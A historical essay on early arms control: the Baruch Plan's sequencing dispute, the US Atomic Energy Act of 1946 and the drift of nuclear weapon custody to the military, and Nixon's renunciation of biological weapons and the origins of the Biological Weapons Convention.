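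The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that the Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the Soviet offers that followed were for periodic visits to plants that states had declared. According to Wu, they included almost nothing about finding hidden plants.

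### Who moves first

Baruch and Gromyko both called for a world without atomic bombs but disagreed about the order of the steps. The order mattered because each side would be vulnerable at different stages.

A simplified example with two countries shows the problem. The Leader has a few bombs, the plants that made them and the people who know how. The Follower has uranium, a large territory closed to foreigners and a secret programme five years from its first bomb. They agree to follow the sequence the Americans proposed. Two of the time estimates come from 1946. Acheson's committee thought the first American disclosures could cut up to a year from a well-equipped country's five-year programme, and Baruch gave the other estimate, twelve months.

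| Stage | Leader | Follower | Who gains by leaving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Has given up some theory; has learned little | Has given up nothing; has learned enough to be four years from a bomb | Follower, by up to a year |
| 2. Uranium survey | Has revealed its own ore; has learned where the Follower's ore is | Has given up the secrecy of its ore and much of its territory; has learned where the Leader's ore is | Leader, which still has every bomb |
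| 3. Authority takes the mines | Has given up new ore but not its bombs or plants; has learned how much the Follower can mine | Has given up the ore its programme needs; has learned little more | Leader, by the most |
| 4. Authority takes the plants and builds some in the Follower's territory | Has given up its plants and production methods; has learned what the Follower's industry can do | Has given up the right to build its own plants; has learned how to make bomb material, and could seize a plant | Leader, but the Follower is now within a year of a bomb |
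| 5. Bombs destroyed | Has given up its bombs; has learned little more | Has given up any hope of a lawful bomb; has learned, through the Authority, how to build one | Neither by much, though whoever seizes a plant first gets a short lead |

The Follower is worst off in the middle of the process. By stage 3 the Leader has what it wanted most, a rival with no uranium, and still has all its bombs. If the Leader stops there, the Follower has little left to withhold, and nobody can punish the only atomic power. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway without losing much. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its veto on punishment while the United States kept its hidden veto.

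Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made much the same criticism in a letter to the President in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the plan made it give up both at the start, while the United States would decide for itself when others had earned its knowledge. Wallace doubted that Americans would accept such terms if the Russians had the monopoly. He wanted the United States to commit itself in advance to disclosing its information and destroying its bombs, either on set dates or in return for specified actions by other countries. Truman dismissed him that September, after he publicly criticised American policy towards the Soviet Union.

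Gromyko's sequence shifts the risk to the Leader, which destroys its bombs within three months while the Follower only promises not to build any. If the Follower breaks that promise, its secret programme is intact. The Leader would still have its experience and probably its plants, so it could rebuild. But even a few months without bombs would have looked dangerous to the United States. Bush warned Acheson's committee that the country had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

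A fairer sequence would have had each side give something at every stage. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the survey began. That trade would not have been quite even, because the United States could resume production after the Soviet Union had irreversibly revealed where its mines were. A disclosure by the United States, such as the size of its stockpile, would have been a closer match.

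In December 1945 Secretary of State Byrnes had taken a looser plan to Moscow, under which a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. That would have shortened the time the Soviet Union spent exposed. But the United States also pressed for a clause requiring each stage to be completed successfully before the next began, and this clause went into the resolution that created the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal's panel had at first avoided discussing the transition almost entirely, because it thought that writing distrust into the plan was bad tactics. It added a chapter on the subject only because Acheson's committee insisted.

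### The vote of December 1946

The main vote came at the end of December 1946, with ten in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe say the vote took place in the Security Council, while Wu, the Carnegie Endowment and the Wilson Center say it took place in the Atomic Energy Commission.

The twelve votes must have come from the Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's eleven members plus Canada. The UN Security Council record of a later debate on the same report lists eleven countries, with a Canadian representative joining them at the table.

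The countries voted on the Commission's first report to the Council, not on a treaty. The report was based largely on the American proposals, though by then even ownership of the mines had become optional. According to OSTI's *international control*, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet veto mattered only at the next step, in the Council, which sent the issue back to the Commission in March 1947 for a second report.

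The talks continued for almost three more years, although OSTI considers the plan no longer viable by early 1947. In 1948 the Security Council took up the Commission's third report, which recorded a deadlock (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet test.

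### Why international control failed

Some of the obstacles had little to do with negotiating skill. The two governments were already in conflict in several parts of the world, and each wanted the other to give up something it depended on for security, the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. American planners considered unrestricted inspection a technical necessity, but Stalin saw it as letting foreigners look around his country. Some Americans did hope the plan would do more than control uranium. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, suggested that it might help open up Soviet society, and Acheson had to discourage the idea.

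Stalin had also already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. This is good first-hand evidence, though a late recollection. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so his account does not show what Stalin would have done if he had believed an American offer.

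He had reason not to. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost any hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. Byrnes had come to favour cooperation only after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, Truman never really supported giving up the stockpile and sharing atomic secrets with the Soviet Union. Congress was wary too. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after Baruch assured the committee in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. A domestic atomic energy bill, which Congress was debating at the same time, strictly limited information sharing.

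American policy was also muddled. Between November 1945 and June 1946, Bush, the State Department, Lilienthal's panel and Baruch each produced a plan, and the plans differed on stages, mines and punishment. The people who best understood the technology left just as the negotiations began. Wu criticises the United States for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from an agreement.

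Dropping Baruch's terms would probably not have won Soviet agreement, though they certainly made the plan easier to reject and often get most of the blame for its failure. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and turned against the version Baruch presented. But Gromyko also objected to international ownership itself, the central proposal of the original report. He called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an outside body interfere in a country's internal affairs.

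Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes that removing one would not have changed the result. This seems right for a complete system of international ownership in 1946. If Baruch had dropped the punishments and kept the veto, Stalin would still have had to admit foreign surveyors and stop his programme while the United States kept its bombs. If the United States had offered to give up its bombs first, the Senate would have had to approve.

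### Would a better or earlier offer have worked?

Oppenheimer accepted that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation, but he did not think Americans should stop there. He described the Baruch Plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement." According to Summerscales, he complained that the United States had never taken the matter up directly with Soviet leaders at the highest level, and had relied on a United Nations forum with no real diplomatic power. He also complained that it had called for openness while guarding its own secrets.

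The case for approaching Stalin earlier, as Bohr had urged in 1944, is stronger than the case for better wording in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe date the growth of mistrust between the two countries to early 1945, and Stalin launched his crash programme only after Hiroshima. An earlier offer would have reached him before he had committed so much to a bomb of his own. He might well have refused anyway, and learning that his ally was building such a weapon could just as easily have led him to start the crash programme a year sooner.

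A better offer in 1946 might have secured a smaller agreement, such as a pause in bomb production in return for a limited exchange of information about uranium. Neither government tried this, so the failure of the Baruch Plan does not show that such an agreement was impossible. The Soviet shift on inspection that autumn is weak evidence that there was room to bargain. But the Wilson Center warns that Stalin's attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement possible or desirable. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal served that purpose whether or not he meant it.

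Even a signed treaty might not have lasted. The panel had assumed that rich uranium ore occurs in only a few kinds of places, so one body could own or watch nearly all of it. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more uranium than expected, and owning all the mines was no longer workable, according to Summerscales. The Authority would have needed far more inspectors than its designers intended, in countries that would have joined partly because they expected few.

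### What survived

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain, Atoms for Peace, in which the United States would share some of its nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. In 1957 this led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still checks civilian nuclear work. The Agency oversees nuclear material but does not own the world's mines and plants. Its inspectors, as Wu noted in 1972, are specialists in accounting for nuclear material, not the researchers Lilienthal's panel had imagined.

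The panel's emphasis on controlling materials more than knowledge survived, and Summerscales finds it in every later scheme to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Verification also became less intrusive, because satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling let countries detect some nuclear activity from outside. But the Agency largely uses the method the panel had rejected, which is to inspect atomic programmes that remain in national hands. Summerscales names India and Pakistan among the countries that accepted nuclear help for peaceful purposes and later built bombs.

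## Civilian control at home: the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While diplomats argued about who should control atomic energy in the world, Congress decided who should control it in the United States. That decision needed no foreign government's consent, and unlike the Baruch Plan it took effect. On 1 January 1947, five months after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the army handed its bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. (The United Nations body that heard Baruch had almost the same name. From here on, "the Commission" means the American one.)

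Civilian control means that officials outside the armed forces hold authority over a weapon or its production. That authority has four parts, and a government can give any of them to soldiers while keeping the rest:

- Ownership: who owns the uranium, the plutonium and the plants that produce them.
- Manufacture: who builds the weapons, and how many.
- Custody: who physically keeps the finished weapons.
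- Use: who may order an attack with them.

In 1945 and 1946 people argued mainly about the first two, and about how freely scientists could work and publish. After 1947 the main dispute was over custody, partly because for several years there was no written rule about use.

### The May-Johnson bill

Stimson's Interim Committee started drafting a bill before the war ended. Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, an outside lawyer, worked on the text. Representative May and Senator Johnson introduced it, and on 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to pass it.

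The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission with a full-time Administrator and Deputy Administrator. Serving military officers could have sat on the commission and held both full-time jobs, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have faced a fine of up to $100,000 and a prison sentence. The maximum sentence was ten years according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, but five according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

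May held a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant all testified in favour. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge were furious, because they had put up with army control of research during the war but saw no reason for it in peacetime. Szilard, Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion" and went to Washington to lobby. The scientists set up a federation there with a small office and one secretary. Some talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Guilty Men*. The Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and a large trade union federation took their side, and May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October.

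Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, though with some misgivings. Whether a scientist had been advising the government on policy was a better guide to his position than seniority. Bush, Conant, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had all worked with the Interim Committee, whose bill this was. Within the laboratories, the split was largely between senior scientists and their juniors, but the bill's opponents also included Urey, who had discovered heavy hydrogen, and Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933.

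Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan then used a procedural manoeuvre to hold up the bill in the Senate. John Snyder, one of Truman's advisers, told him that the bill neglected research into peaceful uses. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

### Was it really a military bill?

Opponents called May-Johnson a "military" bill, but *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) says this was "not entirely true". The bill allowed officers to fill the top posts but did not require it. The National WWII Museum says that civilians were meant to hold these posts, and that the President could appoint officers only after declaring a security threat. The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists also complained that the commission would not answer to the President or anyone else. This serious objection would apply equally to an all-civilian commission.

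The law that replaced the bill was no more lenient in some respects. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (US Congress, 1946), a person who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also required a military officer to head the division for military uses, one of the Commission's four divisions.

Still, the two bills differed on military control, the point that mattered most to the army. Under May-Johnson, an officer could have run the whole programme. According to Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill*, Groves objected that the new bill had weak security rules, gave the military too small a role and put atomic weapons in civilian custody.

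### The McMahon bill and Vandenberg's amendment

Brien McMahon, a new senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. With Condon as its adviser, the committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December 1945.

The first draft was close to what the scientists wanted. It promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information", according to *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*, a history from the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Congress removed that promise as suspicion of the Soviet Union grew during 1946.

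Vandenberg's amendment made the main concession to the armed forces. It created a Military Liaison Committee of army and navy representatives, because he did not want "a single closed door" between the Commission and either the military or Congress. The Commission had to consult this committee on anything the committee thought had a military use, including how bombs were stored. The committee could appeal the Commission's decisions to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and either could take the matter to the President.

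The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July. A joint conference then removed most of the House's substantive changes.

### How the Act worked

The President appointed five full-time commissioners, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could sustain a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move the mined ore. The Commission was much like the international Authority that Lilienthal's panel had proposed in March, except that it was national and left the mines in private hands.

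The Commission also made the bombs, but the President had to approve production at least once a year.

"Restricted data" meant any information about how to make or use atomic weapons, produce fissionable material or generate power from it. This information was secret from the start, no matter who discovered it, until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The FBI had to investigate people before they could work for the Commission or see restricted data under one of its contracts, with temporary exceptions for emergencies and for staff of the wartime project.

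Congress set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for oversight. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

The Act dealt with custody of atomic weapons in one sentence. It let the President order the Commission, "from time to time", to hand weapons over to the army and navy for whatever purpose he thought the country's defence required. The Act did not limit how many weapons he could transfer, require an emergency or give Congress a vote. It also had no provision on who could order an atomic attack.

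### Truman's refusal in 1948

When Truman asked about the stockpile in April 1947, he was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 atomic bombs, none of them assembled. The military still wanted custody of them, and pressed harder as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

The two sides met Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, asked for the entire stockpile. According to Wellerstein's (2025) history of Truman's atomic policy, Forrestal made four arguments. He said that split control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon regularly before they could rely on it. He also said that the military could store bombs closer to where it would need them, and that experience with the bombs would help improve their design.

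Lilienthal, now the Commission's chairman, had technical answers to some of this. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. But Lilienthal told Truman that the real issue was broad policy, and that the President needed no instruction from him on that. According to his notes, now in the National Security Archive (1948), the meeting lasted fifteen minutes.

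The military weakened its own case. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after hearing customers' complaints. Truman replied, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." It killed women, children and unarmed people, he said, so they could not treat it like a rifle or a cannon. Royall, who had helped draft the May-Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

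Truman turned Forrestal down two days later. In a public statement reprinted by the Truman Library (1948), he called custody of atomic weapons one of "the proper functions of the civil authorities". Forrestal recorded that the President might reconsider after the November election, so principle was probably not Truman's only reason. But he did not change his mind once the election was over.

### How the military got the bombs

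Civilian custody of the bombs already depended on the military more than it appeared to. By 1950 the Baker storage site had about 500 military staff and 11 from the Commission. Soldiers guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs there under Commission supervision, and the Commission had no plan for doing this work without them.

The bombs' design also made it possible to hand them over in stages. Each early bomb had a removable core of fissionable material and could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bombs without cores for training. After the Korean War began, he let them store more coreless bombs in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers, while the cores stayed in the United States, ready to be flown out.

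In April 1951 Truman approved the transfer of nine complete bombs, which went to Guam, without consulting the Commission. Its new chairman, Gordon Dean, heard about the military's request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met. By then at least one commissioner thought civilian custody was "an empty concept".

Eisenhower went much further. In June 1953 he approved sending nuclear cores to match the coreless bombs already at sea or at overseas bases under sole American control. For a time the Commission kept custody of the largest bombs, those above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1956 it let military officers act as its custodians, and in February 1959 Eisenhower gave the Defense Department full custody of these bombs wherever the department had sent them.

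| Date | Bombs in the stockpile | Complete bombs in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| June 1947 | 13 | None |
| June 1948 | 56 | None |
| June 1951 | 438 | 9 |
| January 1953, Eisenhower takes office | About 1,000 | No more than 9 |
| June 1959 | 12,305 | All those sent to bases and ships |
| January 1961, Eisenhower leaves office | About 18,000 | About 90 per cent |

The tenth of the stockpile that the Commission still held in 1961 was larger than the whole stockpile eight years earlier, so the percentages exaggerate how much it gave up. But it had stopped fighting for the principle. According to a paper that the White House aide Sam Belk forwarded that year, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the Commission made no concerted effort after the spring of 1956. That paper summarised one by the Commission's chairman, and Belk read it as a clumsy argument for letting the Commission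 keep its weapons. The account was hardly neutral, but the Commission had no obvious reason to exaggerate how completely it had given up.

The Commission lasted until 1974, when the government divided its work between a regulatory agency and a research agency, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*. Weapons production stayed with civilians, first at the research agency and later at the Department of Energy.

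### Held, eroded or moved?

The answer is different for each of the four parts of civilian control.

| Part | Under the 1946 Act | In January 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of material and plants | Commission | Commission |
| Manufacture | Commission, with the President's yearly approval | Commission, with the President's yearly approval |
| Custody | Commission, unless the President ordered a transfer | Mostly the armed forces |
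| Use | Not covered | President, who had given commanders some authority in advance |

Wellerstein argues that civilians lost custody of US nuclear weapons through many small decisions, without a major change of policy. In his account, the Soviet bomb and the Cold War made speed seem more important, and later commissioners either trusted the military more than Lilienthal had or cared less about civilian custody. Newer bombs also came with the core sealed inside, so civilians could no longer keep it separately. He adds that designers could have kept removable cores if civilian custody had still been the priority, so the sealed designs seem to have been as much a result of the change as a cause.

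The wording of the Act also made this easy, because it set civilian custody as the default but let the President override it as often as he liked. Truman and Eisenhower worked under essentially the same sentence on transfers, which Congress left largely unchanged when it rewrote the Act in 1954. The military held no more than nine complete bombs under Truman but most of the stockpile under Eisenhower.

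Authority over the bomb's use was also moving to the President, but through orders and policy rather than legislation. Stimson, not Truman, had formally approved the plan to bomb Japan. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman stopped further atomic attacks unless he expressly ordered them. According to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, nobody turned this into a general policy for three years. In May 1948 Royall was still asking whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could launch an atomic attack on their own initiative. That September, the National Security Council answered in a paper called NSC-30 that the decision was the President's. In 1950 the White House said that only the President could authorise the bomb's use "by law", but no such law existed.

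This gap is the best argument that civilian custody did some good. Until September 1948, the only firm barrier to the military deciding to use the bomb was that it did not have custody of any. Wellerstein thinks a more casual attitude to the bomb in those years could have been disastrous, particularly in crises over Europe and China. This is impossible to prove, but it fits what Forrestal's side told Truman during the Berlin blockade. Custody mattered less after NSC-30, because soldiers could hold a bomb without having permission to use it, but it still mattered. In 1957 Eisenhower authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances without asking him first, which would have meant little if they had not had the weapons.

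Power moved to the President, but this still left a civilian in charge, as the Act's supporters had wanted. They lost a second civilian body with custody of the bombs. In 1948, a President who wanted to use the bombs would have needed the Commission to hand them over, so its members would at least have known. By 1961, the armed forces held most of the stockpile, and the President could go to them directly.

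### What the Act cost

Of the law's drawbacks, secrecy affected the scientists most directly. Their campaign had begun as a protest against secrecy, but the resulting law made a whole field of knowledge secret by default. The rules also hindered the army. Even empty bomb casings counted as restricted data, so a soldier needed a full FBI investigation to look at one. By the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, was accusing the Commission of avoiding anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces", as Hewlett and Duncan recount in *Atomic Shield*.

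Supporters of the Act could reply that the May-Johnson bill would also have imposed secrecy, and that the Act directed the Commission both to guard secrets and to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas. The Act also funded research on a large scale. The National WWII Museum goes further and credits the scientists with relaxing the limits on sharing knowledge. This claim is hard to reconcile with a law that allowed the death penalty for some offenders, although it may be fair for research far removed from weapons.

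Britain complained that the law shut it out after it had joined the wartime project and sent its scientists to America. The Act barred any exchange of information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that in practice the British and Canadians had no access to restricted data, and it describes a substantial rift between Britain and the United States.

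The Act was not the only cause of the rift with Britain. By February 1946, officials were already drafting a promise of "prior consultation" to replace the stronger Quebec Agreement. The Act also did not push Britain into building its own bomb, since Zaidi and Dafoe trace the restart of the British project to the bombing of Japan. Any later treaty or agreement that Congress approved would override the Act, but Britain would have needed the support of the Congress that had just voted for the restrictions.

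The last criticism is that the domestic fight used up energy that scientists should have spent on international control. This is plausible given the dates. The fight over the two bills ran from October 1945 to July 1946, and the United States developed and presented its international plan within those same months. The scientists' federation was tiny, and Szilard and Urey had limited time.

But most of the people who shaped the international plan were not lobbying against May-Johnson. Oppenheimer, Bush and Conant had accepted or supported the bill. The scientists' campaign also helped the case for international control, since one of their main arguments was that army control would lead other countries to think America saw atomic energy only as a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe note that by the end of 1945 scientists had organised groups calling for international control. Those groups might have had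 a much smaller audience without the fight in Congress. And Stalin had ordered his own bomb before the May-Johnson bill reached Congress, so a few more months of lobbying in Washington would probably not have changed his answer to the international plan.

The text of the Act harmed the negotiations more than the time spent debating it did. Congress required safeguards before even industrial information could leave the country, and the Soviet Union was rejecting that same order of steps at the United Nations. A treaty could have overridden the rule, but until there was one, American negotiators could offer very little information as a first step.

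## Giving up a weapon without inspection: the biological weapons ban

In 1946 Baruch insisted that the United States would keep its atomic bombs until inspections were working and violators faced certain punishment. President Richard Nixon set no conditions when he announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, which spread disease or natural poisons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, made much the same promise binding on every state that joined, but it had no inspectors.

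Nixon's renunciation committed the United States to giving up biological weapons without waiting for other states, and a later president could have reversed it by signing another order. The Convention is a treaty, so a government that breaks it violates a commitment to all the other parties. Neither the announcement nor the treaty was enough to establish whether a particular laboratory was making weapons. That requires verification, which a treaty can almost entirely lack even when its ban is complete.

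### The American arsenal and the 1969 review

The American programme began in 1942. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, recounted its history in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom* for Issues in Science and Technology. In 1944 Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to use if Germany attacked Britain with germs first. The Americans built a huge plant in Indiana, but it was still preparing for production when the war ended. Afterwards American officials gave Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor who had tested germs on prisoners, immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data. In 1953 the army added a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

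By the late 1960s the US Army had seven biological agents. Three were meant to kill (anthrax, tularemia and botulinum toxin), and four were meant to make people too ill to fight (brucellosis, Q fever, Venezuelan equine encephalitis and a toxin from staphylococcus bacteria). The army stored bomblets and spray tanks full of these agents in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff. Although the United States had possessed biological weapons for years, its forces had never come to depend on them.

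Congress had become hostile to chemical and biological warfare, partly because a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong in 1968 and killed about 3,000 sheep. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of policy. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May. It took six months and involved every agency concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons to be able to retaliate in kind, but the review found that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Nixon announced his decision a week after the National Security Council discussed the review.

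The announcement left open what to do about toxins. A toxin comes from a living organism but cannot multiply, so officials could argue that it was a chemical weapon, which Nixon had not given up. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had broken the President's order by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people.

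Nixon's written order also allowed defensive research. Scientists could study how an enemy might attack, as far as they needed to work out a defence. This exception is reasonable, since testing an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax, but it also meant that the American government alone decided which research counted as defensive.

### Did the weapons work?

Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Historians often give the related explanation that the weapons had so little military value that the United States lost nothing by giving them up. Tucker calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false", and he has good evidence from the army's own trials.

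In 1964, the United States tested biological weapons over the Pacific in Operation Shady Grove. On twenty nights, an attack aircraft released infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys, spaced along a line up to 100 miles long. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If its length stayed constant, the cloud swept about 1,900 square miles, roughly three times the area of Greater London. Other trials showed that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather. None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic.

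But a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to an army. The Pacific trials took place at night, when there is no sunlight to kill the bacteria, and over open water, with a steady breeze and no hills or buildings in the way. The diseases also take days to develop, so an attack would not immediately stop advancing troops. Regis, who describes the trials in detail, concludes that germs are "exceedingly poor weapons" because they are silent, invisible and slow, and so cannot frighten an enemy into surrendering. Tucker thinks an invisible weapon could be more terrifying, and points out that veterans of the 1991 Gulf War found the threat of an Iraqi germ attack one of the most stressful parts of the war. This is good evidence that germ weapons frighten soldiers, but not that they help an army win battles.

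The trials therefore disprove the claim that biological weapons would not work, but not the review's narrower finding that the United States had little need for them. It already had nuclear weapons, which could destroy a city at once and in any weather. A country without nuclear weapons could have read the same trial results and decided to start a biological weapons programme.

### Why Nixon gave them up

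That possibility is one of the better explanations for Nixon's decision. Tucker thinks it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which a poorer state could use to offset the American nuclear arsenal. On this view, the renunciation was meant to mislead other states into thinking biological weapons were not worth the effort.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been making a similar argument for years. In 1963, as a consultant to the government's arms control agency, he visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, and asked an officer why the country wanted biological weapons. The officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson took this as a reason to get rid of them, because the richest country in the world had nothing to gain from making mass killing cheap.

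Meselson was also unusually well placed to say so. He and Kissinger had been colleagues at Harvard, and according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012), they discussed the question after running into each other at an airport. Meselson had already helped gather more than 5,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against these weapons. The foundation's account needs some caution, because the foundation exists to promote Nixon's reputation and wrongly says that he stopped all research, but Meselson did advise Kissinger during the review. His advice suited the President's interests, and the Secretary of Defense was already open to it, whereas the advice Bohr brought to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 went against what they wanted.

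Nixon did not need to wait for the Soviet Union to give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Such a threat protects a country even if its rivals keep their biological weapons. In 1946, the United States would have had no comparable deterrent if it had given up the bomb.

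The Vietnam War probably had more to do with the timing. In 1969 the United States faced heavy criticism at home and abroad for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Tucker suggests that Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to deflect this criticism, while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. If so, the decision did little to deflect it. Three weeks after the announcement, the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, already covered tear gas and herbicides.

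These reasons support one another, and the nuclear arsenal seems the most important. Without it, the army would have had a much better case for keeping biological weapons as a deterrent, and the protests and Meselson probably would not have overcome that case. The fear of a cheap weapon explains why Nixon ended the programme publicly instead of letting it run down quietly, as he wanted other governments to hear about it.

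### What the British draft had and the Convention lost

Britain had begun work on a treaty before Nixon acted. The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and many states had joined it on the understanding that they could still retaliate in kind, so they kept stockpiles. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which more armies wanted to keep. It produced a draft treaty in July 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both until March 1971. That August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts, which became the basis of the Convention.

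Under Article I, the treaty's central rule, parties must never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They must also never have weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents. The article does not list forbidden germs or set a limit in grams. A laboratory can keep a flask of anthrax to test vaccines, but the same anthrax becomes illegal if the government means to put it in a bomb. This wording let the treaty cover organisms that nobody could make in 1972, but it also means an inspector would have to judge a laboratory's purpose.

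The other articles require parties to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful uses, and forbid them to help anyone else acquire such weapons. Parties must adopt any domestic measures needed to comply, and must help a state that suffers an attack. In return, they promise to share biology for peaceful purposes, which matters a good deal to poorer states.

The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* points out that the Convention allows programmes for defence against biological weapons, and that it does not itself ban their use but leaves that ban to the Geneva Protocol. However, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the UN office that serves the treaty, includes use among the things the Convention "effectively prohibits".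 The difference has little practical effect, because a state cannot use a weapon without first having it, and the parties agreed in 1996 to read the treaty as covering use.

The British draft was stricter in other ways too.

| | Nixon's decisions, 1969–70 | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The United States | All parties | All parties |
| Production and stockpiles | Given up | Ban | Ban |
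| Use | Given up | Ban in all circumstances | Left to the Geneva Protocol |
| Research | Defensive only | Ban on research aimed at making weapons | Not mentioned |
| Checking | None by other countries | UN Secretary-General investigates alleged use; other complaints go to the Security Council | Complaints go to the Security Council |

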